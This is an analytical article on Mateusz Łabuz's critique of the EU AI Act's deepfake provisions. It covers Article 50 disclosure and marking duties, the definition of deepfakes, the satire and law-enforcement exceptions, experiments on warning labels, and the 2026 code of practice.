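# Mateusz Łabuz on the EU AI Act's deepfake rules: important signal or missed opportunity

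## Łabuz's verdict and the rules it judges

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. A small part of it defines deepfakes as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic, and sets out who must disclose that such content is artificial. Mateusz Łabuz, a Polish researcher who specialises in deepfakes, published an assessment of these rules the year they were adopted. He judged them an important step, but "just a transitional phase".

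That phrase comes from his summary of the study on the University of Sydney's site, *Deep Fakes and the AI Act*. The study, Łabuz (2024), *Deep fakes and the Artificial Intelligence Act*, appeared in the journal *Policy & Internet*. Łabuz does not quite choose between the two options in its subtitle, "an important signal" and "a missed opportunity". He credits the negotiators with progress, but adds that their solutions "should only be an introduction to a more strict protection of individuals". In the summary he says that the balance between the two is still open and that he is optimistic. He thinks the rules need clarification, standardisation and above all enforcement.

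Łabuz asks how the AI Act regulates deepfakes and what its main shortcomings are in doing so. He presumes in the second question that there are shortcomings, so the interest of the paper lies in which ones he picks and how much weight he gives them.

Łabuz came to the subject from diplomacy. His 2023 paper on the draft law, *Regulating Deep Fakes in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists him at Poland's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and at Chemnitz University of Technology, where he earned a doctorate on deepfakes and synthetic media. He joined the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg (IFSH) in November 2024 and now heads its project on international cybersecurity, according to the institute's profile, *Dr Mateusz Łabuz*. The Pulaski Foundation's profile, *Mateusz Łabuz*, also lists a posting at the Polish embassy in Berlin and a seat on a Polish justice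 ministry task force on children's online safety.

Łabuz's other work covers the political and sexual harms that recur in his criticism of the Act. In *On the way to deep fake democracy?*, Łabuz and Nehring (2024) examined the use of deepfakes around elections in eleven countries in 2023. He and Maria Pawelec also wrote a paper that the University of Tübingen announced as a *Policy-Paper on sexualising deepfakes* (2025). He returned to the Act in a 2025 article in Polish, listed in IFSH's *Publications by Mateusz Łabuz*, whose title begins, in translation, "Weaknesses, oversights, but also a step forward". Judging by the title, his view had not changed much in a year.

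### Risk classes and the duties of Article 50

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans some practices, such as scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. High-risk systems, such as AI components in medical devices, must meet requirements before they reach the market. Most other systems carry few duties or none. Deepfakes fit badly into this scheme because the Act neither bans them in general nor lists them as high-risk, but still attaches transparency duties to them. In 2023 Łabuz called the result a "quasi-category", commonly known as limited risk, which also includes chatbots. Article 50(6) leaves the high-risk requirements untouched, so a system can be subject to both those requirements and the transparency duties.

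Article 50 places the transparency duties on providers and deployers. *Article 3*, on the European Commission's site, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission takes "authority" to mean responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used, which does not require technical control. A newspaper that makes a video with someone else's online tool is therefore a deployer.

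In the European Commission's published text, *Article 50*, paragraph 2 requires providers to ensure that synthetic audio, images, video and text carry a machine-readable signal and can be detected as artificial. The technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", and providers may take the cost into account. The duty applies whether or not the output is a deepfake, so it covers a picture of a dragon as well as a forged speech by a minister. It does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing or leave the user's material substantially unchanged, or systems that the law authorises for detecting and prosecuting crime.

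Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is artificially generated or manipulated. It again makes an exception for criminal investigations, and it sets a lighter disclosure rule for evidently artistic, satirical or similar works. Under Article 50(5), people must receive the information clearly, in accessible form, and no later than their first exposure to the content. Orrick notes that, on the Commission's reading, people should be able to perceive the disclosure without technical tools, so a provider's hidden signal cannot replace it.

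Suppose an advertising agency uses a commercial video generator to make a lifelike clip of a mayor praising a brand of coffee. The company behind the generator must build the marking into the clip, and the agency must add a label that viewers notice when the clip starts. If a teenager makes the same clip at home for fun, the company must still mark it, but nobody has to add a label because the teenager is not a deployer.

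### From the 2021 proposal to the adopted text

This division of labour came late. The deepfake provision went through three versions, and Łabuz's 2023 paper deals with the two drafts that preceded the final text. He wrote it while the EU institutions were still negotiating and warned that adoption of the Act might make the paper obsolete.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021. The deepfake rule, then Article 52(3), required users of an AI system that produced deepfakes to disclose that the content was artificial. The proposal did not specify how, when or to whom. Its list of defined terms did not include deepfakes, so a description in Article 52(3), followed by the words "deep fake" in brackets, served as the definition.

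In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted amendments that filled in much of this. They added a formal definition of deepfakes to Article 3, but it covered only depictions of persons. Disclosure had to be "appropriate, timely, clear and visible", reach people by their first exposure to the content, and name its maker whenever possible. Parliament also spelled out exceptions for free expression and the arts, and asked for attention to children and people with disabilities.

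Łabuz greeted the amendments with "cautious optimism". He welcomed the formal definition and the more exact disclosure duty. He also approved of Parliament removing police tools for detecting deepfakes from the high-risk list. The Commission had included them, which put the detectors in a stricter class than the deepfakes themselves, and he thought this made no sense.

Łabuz objected that Parliament's definition of deepfakes left out the objects, places and events that the Commission's description included. The amended Article 52(3) mentioned text but the definition did not, which left the status of AI-written text unclear. He criticised the rules for placing the duty to disclose deepfakes on users alone, not on the companies that supplied the tools, and he agreed with critics who objected to the lack of sanctions for ignoring that duty. He wanted the recitals, the explanatory preamble to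 an EU law, to describe the harm that deepfakes do. He also proposed moving narrowly described groups of deepfakes into the high-risk class and banning sexual ones.

The adopted text of 2024 kept Parliament's idea of a formal definition, returned to the Commission's wider range of subjects, and added the provider's marking duty. It compares with Łabuz's main requests and approvals of 2023 as follows.

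| Łabuz's position in 2023 | The text adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| The Act should define deepfakes formally | Met, in Article 3(60) |
| The definition should cover objects, places and events, not only persons | Met |
| AI-written text should have a rule of its own, apart from deepfakes | Met, in the second part of Article 50(4) |
| Providers should carry duties too | Met, through marking under Article 50(2) |
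| Disclosure should come by the first exposure | Met, in Article 50(5) |
| Breaches should carry sanctions | Met, through fines |
| The definition should omit the words "to a person" | Not met |
| Satire and art should carry the same disclosure duty as other deepfakes | Not met; the lighter disclosure rule remains |
| EU laws should describe deepfakes consistently | Not met, in his judgement of 2024 |
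| The most harmful deepfakes should face a stricter class or a ban | Not met in 2024 |

FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Łabuz had also complained that Parliament left the word "timely" out of its rule for satirical and artistic works. Article 50(5) fixes this smaller fault by requiring all disclosures under Article 50(4), including those for satirical and artistic works, to be made by the time of first exposure.

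Among the unmet points, the return of "to a person" matters little, since the phrase refers to the viewer who might be misled and does not limit what a deepfake can depict. The legislators also dropped Parliament's requirement to name the maker, which matters more in practice to anyone trying to trace a fake. Łabuz cared most about stricter treatment of the worst deepfakes, but the legislators made no change there. The 2024 paper therefore differs in substance from the 2023 paper, because most of his technical complaints no longer applied by then and the remaining dispute was largely about which harms the law should address.

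None of this shows that the negotiators followed his advice. Other scholars had already raised several of the same objections, as he acknowledges, and his paper came out only in late October 2023. He had also expected little from the Act. In 2023 he called the draft's protection against deepfakes "basic at best" and told readers not to expect a breakthrough against sexual deepfakes. When he described the Act as a foundation a year later, he was judging it against those low expectations.

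### When the duties apply

The Act entered into force in 2024, but Article 50 did not apply until 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, added Article 111(4) to the Act. This gave providers whose generative systems were already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. The law firm Lewis Silkin points out in *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) that newer systems got no extension. The extension did not apply to the deployer's label, which has been compulsory since August. FEDIL says content that was already public by then does not need a retroactive label.

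The transitional period has ended, so the marking and labelling obligations now bind everyone within the scope of Article 50. The same amending regulation postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. If deepfakes had been classed as high-risk, as some critics wanted, those requirements would not yet apply to them. The regulation also added a ban on certain AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes, which has applied since 2 December 2026.

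Two further documents explain how to comply, and neither is binding. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are dated 20 July 2026, thirteen days before the duties began. A voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling had come out in June. Signing it does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with Article 50, according to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation. The two documents came two years after the law and offer the sort of clarification and standardisation that Łabuz had said the rules would need.

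### The charges

Łabuz's main charges, as he put them in his summary for the University of Sydney, concern the Act in its 2024 form:

- The Act fails to address sexual deepfakes, even symbolically in its recitals, and this is its biggest shortcoming.
- Its authors concentrated on disinformation and politics, although non-consensual pornography is a key use of video deepfakes.
- The choice of the limited-risk class is open to dispute, given how much damage some deepfakes do.
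- Professional producers of disinformation will not comply with any disclosure rule.
- Disclosure does not prevent the harm to a person whom a sexual deepfake depicts.
- Private individuals owe no label under the Act, which leaves it to online platforms to demand one from them.
- Three EU laws describe deepfakes in slightly different words, and the AI Act alone does so in two ways.

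## What counts as a deepfake, and which uses are excepted

A deployer owes a deepfake label only if the content is a deepfake in the Act's sense, so the definition decides how far the duty reaches. In 2023 Łabuz broke the European Parliament's draft definition into four aspects, which he called technical, typological, subjective and effectual. The adopted wording of Article 3(60) divides in the same way:

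- Technique: the content is "AI-generated or manipulated". A forgery that someone paints by hand in an ordinary image editor is not a deepfake.
- Medium: it is "image, audio or video content". Written text has a rule of its own.
- Subject: it "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events".
- Effect: it "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

Content has to meet all four conditions. A survey by A. Fernandez, which Łabuz cites, found that scholars' definitions treat only two features as mandatory, the use of AI and the potential to deceive. Łabuz expected the use of AI to be hard to prove. A good fake may contain no clear trace of the software that made it, and an authority could then fail to show that it is a deepfake. He saw no reasonable alternative to the requirement and left the problem to be worked out in practice. The marking that providers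 must now build into AI output should supply the proof in some cases, but it is unlikely to help when the forger chose a tool without it.

### Places and events as well as people

Łabuz's main example against Parliament's persons-only definition was an AI-made image of an explosion near the Pentagon, which spread on social media in May 2023 and caused short-term losses on the New York Stock Exchange. Under Parliament's wording, it would not have been a deepfake because it did not show a person saying or doing anything. He listed other fake images that could cause unrest without showing people, such as images of natural disasters, war damage and desecrated religious symbols, and falsified satellite images. The adopted definition covers all of these.

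The Pentagon case is a good argument for a broad definition, but the wider definition also covers a lot of ordinary commerce. In its guidelines, the European Commission counts an AI-generated product picture as a deepfake if it makes the goods look better than they are and could mislead buyers, though few people would use the word that way.

Łabuz's complaint about differing descriptions has held up less well. In 2023 he compared the drafts of the AI Act with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, and with a proposed directive on violence against women, and found that each described deepfakes differently. The proposed directive mentioned objects and places in a passage about sexual imagery, where only the person depicted seems to matter. He expected other laws to use the AI Act as their benchmark, and he thought that descriptions of varying scope would make misinterpretation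 more likely.

Meding and Sorge, two German specialists in law and computing, cite Łabuz's 2024 study in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) for the milder view that the AI Act and the DSA had by then reached a basic level of consistency. One remaining discrepancy is the word "appreciably", which comes before "resembles" in Recital 134 of the AI Act but is missing from Article 3(60). On the view they report, this reflects a lack of precision and has no practical influence. The European Commission still reads the word into the article. It requires a high level of similarity between the content and its subject, but they need not be identical.

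Unlike the AI Act's definition, the DSA's description applies whatever tool the forger used. This difference is arguably useful, because a hand-made forgery that falls outside the AI Act can still be covered by the measures that very large platforms take against deceptive content.

### The word "existing"

An AI-generated video might show a weeping nurse describing deaths from a vaccine, when neither the nurse nor the hospital exists. Read literally, Article 3(60) does not cover this case, because the video resembles no existing person, place or event. It would mislead viewers just as much as a fake of a real nurse, and there would be no real nurse to deny it.

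In *A Teleological Interpretation of the Definition of DeepFakes*, Łabuz (2025) describes the AI Act's definition as extensive and multi-faceted, but warns that a narrow reading of "existing" could exclude some synthetic media from the transparency duties. He proposes a teleological interpretation, which reads the word in light of the rule's purpose, and supports it with the system of the Act as a whole. The safeguards would then extend to deepfakes that show no identifiable person, object, place, entity or event that existed beforehand.

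In July 2026 the European Commission reached the same conclusion. Under its guidelines, it is enough that the subject exists, "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed". The Commission also argues from the purpose of Article 50(4), which is to reduce impersonation, deception and fraud. The guidelines exclude subjects that defy nature and have no potential to mislead, such as dragons or elephants driving cars. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake, even though the tower is real. The agreement with Łabuz is not, on its own, evidence that the Commission drew on his article.

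This reading serves the rule's purpose better than the literal one, but it strains the wording. A company facing a fine over an invented spokeswoman could argue that it was entitled to rely on the literal text. The fake nurse is probably covered, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the point.

If a plausible subject is enough, nearly every photorealistic picture meets that part of the definition, so whether it counts as a deepfake depends mostly on the test of effect. The European Commission divides this test into authenticity, which concerns whether the content's source or the way it was made is what it appears to be, and truthfulness, which concerns whether the content is factually accurate. Both depend on context. A cinema audience does not expect the prairie behind live actors to be real, so an AI-generated prairie does not make the film a deepfake, but a fully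 AI-generated actor probably does.

Meding and Sorge found that the Act does not say whose impression decides whether content is a deepfake. The European Commission considers everyone the deployer can reasonably expect to see the content, and rejects the average viewer as the standard. If that audience includes children or elderly people, it may be enough that the content would mislead them.

The deployer's motives are irrelevant under the Commission's test. In 2023, Łabuz argued instead that deepfakes by nature imply an intent to deceive. The Commission's test is easier to enforce because nobody has to prove intent, but it also covers harmless content. One of the Commission's examples of a deepfake is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff on the year's results.

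### Edited photographs

The sharpest objection to the definition is that it includes the word "manipulated", but the Act does not specify where processing ends and manipulation begins. As Meding and Sorge explain, software processes every digital photograph before anyone sees it. A sensor usually records one colour per pixel, so the camera estimates the others, then removes noise and corrects lens distortion. Phones now add AI tools that go much further.

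Meding and Sorge test the definition on two phone features. One, on some Samsung phones, recognises the moon in a picture and adds detail that the camera could not capture. They do not consider the result a deepfake in itself, because the picture is of the real moon and the moon does look like that. They would judge differently if the phone mistook something else for the moon, as happened when a Reddit user photographed a computer screen.

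Google's Best Take is harder to defend. It takes a series of group photos shot within ten seconds and gives each person their best face. One person may have stopped smiling because the others were laughing at a joke at that person's expense, but the finished picture would show everybody enjoying the joke. Meding and Sorge conclude that such a photo may well be a deepfake.

Meding and Sorge also criticise an exception to the provider's marking duty, for systems that "do not substantially alter the input data" or its meaning. They made two altered versions of one photograph, adding a pistol in one and slightly changing the brightness around a hand in the other. They then measured how far each version differed from the original using the root mean squared difference, which is the square root of the average squared change in the pixels' colour values. Both versions scored 1.83, so by this measure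 adding the pistol altered the data no more than changing the brightness did. They wanted the legislators to delete the reference to input data and keep only the one to meaning.

The European Commission has addressed the pistol example through its interpretation of what counts as a substantial alteration. The factors it considers include the effect on meaning, style or intent. In its list of examples, minor cropping, red-eye removal and face blurring need no marking, but replacing faces does, as does adding or removing people in a way that changes a picture's meaning. The list does not mention Best Take, but a provider would struggle to argue that its face swaps are standard editing.

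The deployer's duty to label deepfakes has no exception for standard editing. The Commission reaches a similar result by reading the definition of a deepfake to exclude changes that hardly affect a viewer's judgement of authenticity, such as colour correction or removing a passer-by. Advertisers may replace a background for aesthetic reasons, but substantial AI editing of the background in a news photograph may turn it into a deepfake.

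The line is clearer than it was in 2024, but it is still blurred. Removing a passer-by from a photograph is harmless in a hotel brochure but serious if the passer-by witnessed a crime. Colouring a black-and-white photograph counts as standard editing, although the software has to guess the colours and a museum visitor may think they are the original ones. The Commission says such cases depend on context. Meding and Sorge themselves thought authorities and courts had enough leeway to find sensible solutions case by case. The part of their objection that still holds is that the outcomes are hard to predict, which matters to a company that has to decide whether an image counts as a deepfake before publishing it.

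### Satire, art and fiction

Deployers must still disclose deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous works, but the disclosure rule is lighter. A film studio that recreates a dead actor, for example, must disclose the deepfake by the time of first exposure, but may do so in a way that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the film. The provider's marking duty is unchanged because it has no exception for art. The lighter rule also does not excuse a breach of anyone's rights, and the European Commission mentions personal data and intellectual property in particular.

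In 2023, Łabuz feared that people would use this part of the law to excuse political manipulation as "just joking", citing research on fake news in which satire had served as a cover for extremist ideologies. He also thought that legislators who rely on "evident" satire overestimate how well audiences recognise it. He proposed applying the same transparency duties to all deepfakes, arguing that a label should not be a problem when the joke is obvious and that viewers need one when it is not.

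The draft Łabuz criticised went further than the final law in exempting deepfakes. It would have lifted the duty entirely where a deepfake was necessary for freedom of expression or of the arts. The legislators dropped that exemption, which was part of what worried him.

The lighter rule has serious arguments in its favor. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression in Article 11 and freedom of the arts in Article 13. Łabuz accepted the aim of protecting these freedoms, and he warned that governments might use the fight against deepfakes as a pretext for suppressing speech. But his remedy would burden creative works more than he acknowledges. In the same paper, he recommended that video deepfakes carry a text notice throughout playback. In a feature film with a digitally de-aged lead, that notice would stay on screen for two hours, even though most of the audience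 would already know about the de-aging. A satirist may need the audience to be unsure for a few seconds. Disclosure under Recital 134 is accordingly meant to preserve the work's utility and quality.

His argument is much stronger for short political clips, where a label is a small burden and a misunderstanding can do a lot of harm. A single standard strict enough for these clips would probably be too strict for films.

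The European Commission keeps the lighter rule but interprets the word "evidently" strictly. The nature of the work has to be evident to the people who see it, and ambiguous content needs the ordinary label. Relevant signs include irony or exaggeration, a platform or venue that people associate with satire or art, and what the audience expects. Content that both informs and entertains is treated as informative. A humorous image that places a politician in an invented scene to criticise a policy qualifies for the lighter rule. Realistic AI-generated Holocaust scenes on social media do not, and neither do fake celebrity pictures with no satirical or fictional purpose.

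This greatly weakens the "just joking" excuse, because a maker who later claims humour must show that viewers could see it at the time. But the first person to judge whether viewers can see the humour is the maker, who is not neutral about how obvious the joke is.

A work can be evidently satirical and still "falsely appear" authentic if the joke is clear but the footage looks real, or if part of the audience would miss the joke. Content that nobody in the foreseeable audience would take for genuine is not a deepfake and needs no label.

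Suppose a satirical television programme uses AI to make a lifelike video of a finance minister announcing a tax on umbrellas. The presenter introduces the sketch and mentions that the video was made with AI. The satire is obvious to everyone watching, so the lighter rule applies, and the presenter's remark satisfies it. A viewer then cuts out the twenty seconds in which the minister speaks and posts them on a social network without comment. People who see the clip there are not told that it is satire or that it was made with AI.

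Under the guidelines, it is hard to find anyone who owes these people a label:

- The person who reposted the clip did not use an AI system to make it and is therefore not a deployer. The same would be true of a rival party's press office.
- The social network is not a deployer either if it only hosts the clip. The European Commission encourages platforms to preserve markings, but the AI Act does not oblige them to. The DSA may demand more of the largest ones.
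- The programme is a deployer, but it does not have to consider how third parties spread the clip beyond the audience that it could reasonably foresee.

A regulator could reply that anyone who broadcasts political satire can foresee that others will cut clips from it. The Commission also expects deployers with complex distribution chains to take proportionate measures, such as contracts with distributors, so that labels reach the audience. That is a weak basis for finding a breach when a stranger cut the clip. The provider's marking may survive in the file, but viewers would need a detection tool to find it.

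Łabuz raised this problem in 2023, when he noted that satire can become unrecognisable outside its original context. His single standard would work better here than the law, because the text notice he recommended stays in the picture throughout and would still be visible after the clip was cut. Somebody could still crop it out, but only deliberately, whereas the umbrella clip loses its disclosure through carelessness.

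### Criminal investigations

Deployers do not have to label a deepfake where the law authorises them to use it to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The European Commission gives the example of an AI-generated video that simulates events that never happened. The authorising law can be EU law or national law that complies with it. It must specify the purposes and circumstances of the use and provide safeguards for the rights of third parties, but it need not name a particular AI system. Public authorities other than the police can also rely on the exception. If a police force uses the same software to make a recruitment video containing a deepfake, it must label the deepfake. The exception does not change the procedural rules on documenting, disclosing and admitting evidence.

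In 2023 Łabuz wrote that authorisation by law "does not seem to be controversial" but gave no reason. He came closest to giving one when he defended police detection software, arguing that the malicious use of deepfakes made efficient state countermeasures necessary.

That argument does not quite apply, since a detector exposes fakes and this exception lets the state make them. The draft Łabuz analysed was also broader than the final text, because it excused any use "authorised by law", subject to safeguards, without requiring a link to crime. The adopted exception is easier to defend, but much still depends on how precisely each national parliament defines the deceptions it permits.

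## Whether labels can counter malicious deepfakes

Outside criminal investigations, the AI Act relies on deployers to disclose their own deepfakes. Łabuz argued in 2023 that such a duty cannot stop specialised actors, and called it "obviously irrational" to expect malicious actors to follow disclosure rules. Someone who makes a deepfake to deceive has no reason to label it, so the duty mostly affects people who are willing to comply. Łabuz did expect fewer deepfakes from people with unsophisticated software. His 2024 summary for the University of Sydney applies the point about specialised actors to the adopted text.

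The fact that malicious actors will ignore a labelling duty does not by itself make the duty useless, just as fraud laws are not useless because fraudsters ignore them. It is harder to determine how many harmful deepfakes come from people the duty cannot affect, and whether any other part of the Act covers them.

Two of the recent cases Łabuz relied on have quite different outcomes under today's rules. In 2022 a fake video, which Łabuz attributes to Russia, showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, calling on his troops to surrender. Today its maker might have to label it under Article 50(4), but would obviously not do so. In 2023 a fake video showed Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, announcing the closure of all outdoor swimming pools after violent incidents. A political party that made this video would have to label it. Łabuz blamed the makers' intentions for the failure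 of disclosure in most such cases, but if a private citizen made the Habeck video, the rule would not require anyone to label it, however much unrest it caused.

### Outside the law or out of reach

Suppose a furniture chain clones a famous actor's voice for a radio advertisement. The deployer must label the advertisement. On the European Commission's reading, the chain is the deployer if it decides to use AI and how. If it leaves those decisions to an agency, the agency is the deployer. A chain based outside the EU has the same duty for an advertisement it runs inside the EU. The duty works well here because the chain can be traced and fined, and has a reputation to lose. A criminal who clones the same voice to sell a fake investment has the same duty but will ignore it.

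According to the Commission, the Act excludes deepfakes that individuals share on social media in a personal capacity, so it would not require a private person who publicly posts a fake clip of a mayor to label it. The exclusion does not apply if the activity regularly earns money or if the person acts on behalf of a professional deployer. An influencer who earns a living from such clips must therefore label them, and a political party must label clips that volunteers make under its authority. A broadcaster that shows a private person's clip does not become a deployer, although other rules may require it to add a label.

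This exclusion makes sense for the Commission's example of a personal Christmas card, but less so for a clip that a million strangers see. It covers only "purely personal" activity, and a court could decide that addressing the general public doesn't qualify. Until a court does, private people don't have to label such clips.

A foreign intelligence service that fakes a speech by an EU politician may have to label it. The Commission considers deployers outside the EU bound if they foresee that people in the EU will see the content, and posting it on the open internet is enough. They are not bound if the content reaches the EU through channels they could neither foresee nor control. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a state could argue that a wartime forgery like the surrender video falls outside it. That argument looks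 weaker for an election forgery. But even if the label is compulsory, a regulator would have to prove who made the video and then collect a fine from a foreign government.

The AI Act's labelling duty does not cover people who make deepfakes for private use. It does cover fraudsters and probably intelligence services, but it is hard or impossible to enforce against them. The EU could close the private-use gap with an amendment, which would place some burden on ordinary users, but no amendment would persuade an intelligence service to label its forgeries. Łabuz's argument that malicious actors will not comply is very strong when applied to intelligence services and fraudsters, but it does not explain the private-use gap.

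### What a label does for the viewer

Even a deepfake with a label might mislead people. In 2023 Łabuz adopted a phrase from experts at the Hertie School in Berlin, who had called the draft a "false promise of transparent deep fakes". He pointed to research in which earlier exposure to fake news made it seem more accurate later, and doubted that disclosure would stop this entirely. (His separate objection, that a label does not undo the harm to a person shown in a sexual deepfake, does not depend on what viewers believe.)

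Łabuz's best evidence on labels was an experiment by Dobber and colleagues, a Dutch team, who marked videos green for confirmed, yellow for unconfirmed and red for content with false messages. Łabuz reports that even this basic marking made viewers significantly more sceptical and changed how credible they found the videos. He took it as a model for further work. But the colours showed whether a message was true, whereas a label under the AI Act only shows that AI made or altered the content. A video may also still influence what sceptical viewers believe about the person in it.

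Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in three experiments, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In the first two, American participants watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret, admits to taking a bribe. Some saw a deepfake, some saw a genuine recording of an actor, and a control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. Participants then rated the official's guilt on a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) through 0 ("impossible to say") to +3 (definitely guilty).

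In the first experiment, with 175 participants, those who had been warned that the video was a deepfake still gave an average rating of 0.87, against −0.40 in the control group. The difference was 0.96 standard deviations, which is large. The second experiment, with 275 participants, compared a specific warning with a general one that only mentioned the existence of deepfakes. The average guilt ratings were:

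| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake confession | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Genuine confession | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Confession drowned out by noise | −0.29 | | |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points compared with the control group. With the specific warning, it raised the rating by 0.91 points, so the warning removed about three fifths of the effect. This estimate is rough because each group had only 34 to 48 people. The effect that remained with the warning was 0.60 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 1.05.

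The specific warning was much better than the general one at convincing people that the video was fake, but hardly better at changing their view of the official's guilt. Even participants who believed the warning still relied on the confession. The general warning also made people who saw the genuine confession less willing to believe it.

The third experiment took place in Britain and featured a vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat. Among its 223 participants, those who saw an AI-generated confession with a warning gave an average rating of 1.04, still on the side of believing it. The experiment had no control group without a confession, so this result is harder to interpret.

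The official and the influencer in the three experiments were fictional, and participants knew almost nothing about them except what the video showed. A participant might therefore reasonably have treated the confession as part of the story and answered accordingly. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule out such explanations.

A larger experiment answers part of the objection. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) had 1,250 people in Britain read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run. A control group read only the briefing. The others also watched a deepfake witness accuse a local politician, some after a warning that the video "has been flagged as a deepfake" and was likely to be false. The warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but people who saw it still thought the politician guiltier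 than the control group did.

The warning accounted for about 27% of the variation in whether people thought the video was fake, and about 13% of the variation in guilt scores, leaving aside variation due to the witness's accent. It apparently affected what people believed about the video more than what they believed about the politician. Clark and Lewandowsky also co-wrote this study, so it is not an independent replication, and the politician was still fictional. But the same pattern appeared when participants had information besides the video.

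Both teams showed the warning before the video, and Spearing and colleagues kept it on screen for at least five seconds. A small icon in a busy social media feed could easily have less effect. However, viewers of a fake Zelensky video already know a lot about him and may soon hear him deny it, which could weaken the video's influence. The experiments support Łabuz's view that disclosure does not eliminate the effects of a deepfake, but also suggest that a clear label is well worth having.

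### Marking that does not depend on the forger

Providers must mark their generators' output whoever the customer is, a duty the 2023 drafts lacked. The fraudster's cloned voice and the private person's clip of the mayor will both carry a marking if they came from a compliant commercial generator. A platform that checks for the marking can then label the clip itself. This is the best answer to the argument that forgers won't comply, because labelling no longer depends on their honesty.

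Whether a deepfake is marked depends on which tool the forger uses. The European Commission confirms that complete open-source AI systems fall under Article 50, but developers of open-source components, including models that are not complete systems, do not have to provide the marking. A skilled group can build its own generator from such components and leave the marking out. Most people who want to make a deepfake of a mayor will not go to that trouble. So marking works best against less sophisticated users, the same group Łabuz thought the labelling duty might reach.

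The marking also has to survive until someone checks for it. Some markings are metadata, which is information attached to a file and may be lost when a picture is copied. Others are watermarks, which are patterns in the image or sound itself. The Commission expects providers' tools to recognise their own output after both common alterations and deliberate attacks. It considers metadata less robust and accepts it alone only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output cannot leave the car.

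The Commission sets no minimum survival rate for markings. Providers must follow the generally acknowledged state of the art, but they need not use techniques that are not yet available. A newsroom that knows a generator complies therefore still does not know how often its marking survives when people compress, crop and repost a video. Regulators should ask for that figure, because it matters more than the legal adjective "robust".

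Providers must make a means of detection available. Until common standards for watermarks emerge, they may use their own, provided it works with other providers' tools. Experts warned that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement, according to Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026). Even a perfect detector of markings couldn't show whether an unmarked clip is genuine or came from a tool that never added any.

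Labelling might also help by becoming a habit. Łabuz wanted people to see it as "a standard rather than an arduous obligation", and he cited a German survey by the industry association Bitkom in which 84% of respondents favoured marking deepfakes. Once advertisers and broadcasters routinely label their deepfakes, a professional who does not will find it harder to plead ignorance. But viewers who grow used to labels may come to trust whatever lacks one, which would help forgers who never comply.

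### The code of practice

Independent experts drew up the EU's voluntary code of practice. The European Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have judged it adequate for demonstrating compliance. It has separate sections for providers and deployers. Companies can sign just one, but the Commission does not let them pick individual commitments within it. According to the trade site PPC Land, "will" indicates a mandatory measure in the code, while "encouraged" and "may" indicate optional ones.

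*European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) describes the code's main commitments. Providers who sign agree to make their markings as hard to remove as they can, to offer a detection tool, and to test both before putting a system on the market. The code also encourages them to give users a simple way to add a visible label. Deployers who sign agree to use an icon or label that people notice under normal conditions. The icon or label generally has to be part of the content, which is useful because a caption beside a video can disappear when somebody reposts it.

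By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission's list (2026). The providers' section has 103 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia, whose software Spearing and colleagues used to create their false witness. The list does not include xAI (which develops the chatbot Grok), the image-generation company Midjourney, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, or the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

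A company can comply with the law by other means without signing the code. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, names ElevenLabs among the companies Google works with to promote trust across platforms. The Commission expects non-signatories to explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their measures with those in the code, and they may face more requests for information.

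The deployers' section has 219 signatories, including Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors. None of them was likely to make malicious deepfakes, so the list tends to support Łabuz's point about compliant users. The providers' list matters more for malicious deepfakes because dishonest customers also use those companies' tools.

### What platforms must do

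Łabuz wrote in 2024 that digital platforms would fill the private-use gap "by forcing individual users to clearly label AI creations". The DSA supports this less than his sentence suggests. Under Article 35, very large online platforms and search engines must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the systemic risks of their services. The measures they may use, listed in Article 35(1), include prominent markings on deceptive images, audio and video and an easy way for users to flag such content (point (k)).

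The DSA puts pressure on the largest platforms to deal with deepfakes, but it does not require uploaders to label them. Platforms can require this in their terms of use. Article 35 does not bind smaller platforms. The DSA narrows the gap that Łabuz identified, though a private deepfake can still circulate without a label.

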